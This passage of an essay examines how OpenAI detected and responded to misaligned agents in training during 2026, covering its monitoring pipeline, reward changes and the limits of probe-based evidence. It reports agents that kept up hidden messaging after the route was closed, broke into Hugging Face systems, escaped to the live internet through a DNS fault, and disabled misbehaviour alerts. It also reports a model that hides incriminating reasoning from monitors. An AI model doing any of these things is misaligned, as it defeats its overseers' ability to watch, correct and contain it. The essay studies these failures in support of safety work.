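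Some signals had appeared well before the break-in. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and responders who traced an alert to it in June advised that the test could continue. The model mainly responsible for the incident had trained while the board existed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the route the agents were using, but this did not remove their habit of exchanging messages, and by 8 July they had found another way to do it.

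### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is changing its training data, tasks and rewards. It is adding to its pretraining data more examples of agents behaving safely, including material on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, and filtering out synthetic text that could teach misaligned behaviour. It is also expanding its use of graders that consider how a model completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If these graders work, an agent facing the impossible update time could earn a reward honestly.

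OpenAI is also using more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, which carries the usual risks of putting a detector inside the reward. The company is setting severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a misaligned model immediately, intervene during training, or wait until the next run.

These repairs delayed training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. The expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

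In September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates web addresses and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Training was then paused. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that frontier training should now run without live internet access, which removes the opportunity for all models, regardless of their tendencies.

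The monitoring system OpenAI described in October passes suspicious activity through increasingly thorough automated checks and then to people. The first check normally uses activation probes, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs skip it and go straight to a model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. So the alarms most relevant to repairing a reward come mainly from text, even at a company that uses activation probes widely.

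Detecting misbehaviour doesn't always reveal its cause. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts from a system meant to flag misbehaviour. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". OpenAI has said that in one case an agent disabled security alerts because the user had asked it not to send Slack messages, and it took this to include notifications from the monitor. A misread instruction and a learned tendency to avoid oversight could set off the same alarm, but they call for different changes to training.

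### Whether fewer alarms mean better alignment

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection that also reveals ways to improve alignment. In its November post, OpenAI said that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how well aligned a model is, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

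The system card also offers some evidence that changes to training worked. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A fall in the monitor's recall could therefore account for part of the improvement. For example, if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but recall fell from 80% to 40%, Astra would receive half as many flags.

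OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. It cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Monitorability also fell mostly in tests where researchers told the model to evade the monitor. Still, if chains of thought become less informative, independent activation probes will be more valuable for checking whether a repair has worked.

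One critic of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident objected that the company confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The way OpenAI describes its safeguards gives the criticism some basis. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in its products. It lists such prompts among the ways it steers models "to reduce misalignment". But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without it. The prompt may prevent nearly all the harm for a customer who always uses the product, though it has no effect on how the model behaves wherever someone leaves it out.

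The criticism applies less well to the repairs of tasks and graders, which do change what the model learns. Here the critic worries that the repairs target what went wrong in July, and that the next failure may look different. OpenAI acknowledges this danger and says it is also developing more general methods. A fair test would remove the monitors and protective prompts and use kinds of broken task that played no part in designing the repairs.

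A company may not pay for such repairs on the evidence of a probe, even a good one. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that decision-makers are unlikely to take expensive action because of evidence from a model's internals alone. He imagines a deception probe that fires more when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. A specialist might find that alarming, but Greenblatt expects most people would need to see the model do something recognisably bad.

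Greenblatt nevertheless sees several uses for internal evidence. A probe can lead researchers to an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, though they must avoid searching so hard that any model would appear to misbehave. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of behaviour people have already seen. Finally, it can trigger a commitment a company made in advance, so that nobody needs persuading during a crisis. OpenAI's new thresholds for intervening in training could work this way if the company enforces them.

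His argument matters most when the repair takes a lot of time or money. An engineer who sees 45 alarms on one kind of parcel task can read a few of the transcripts, find the copied charges and fix the tests that afternoon. It would be much harder to persuade a company to abandon months of training because a probe fired, when nobody has seen the model do anything wrong.
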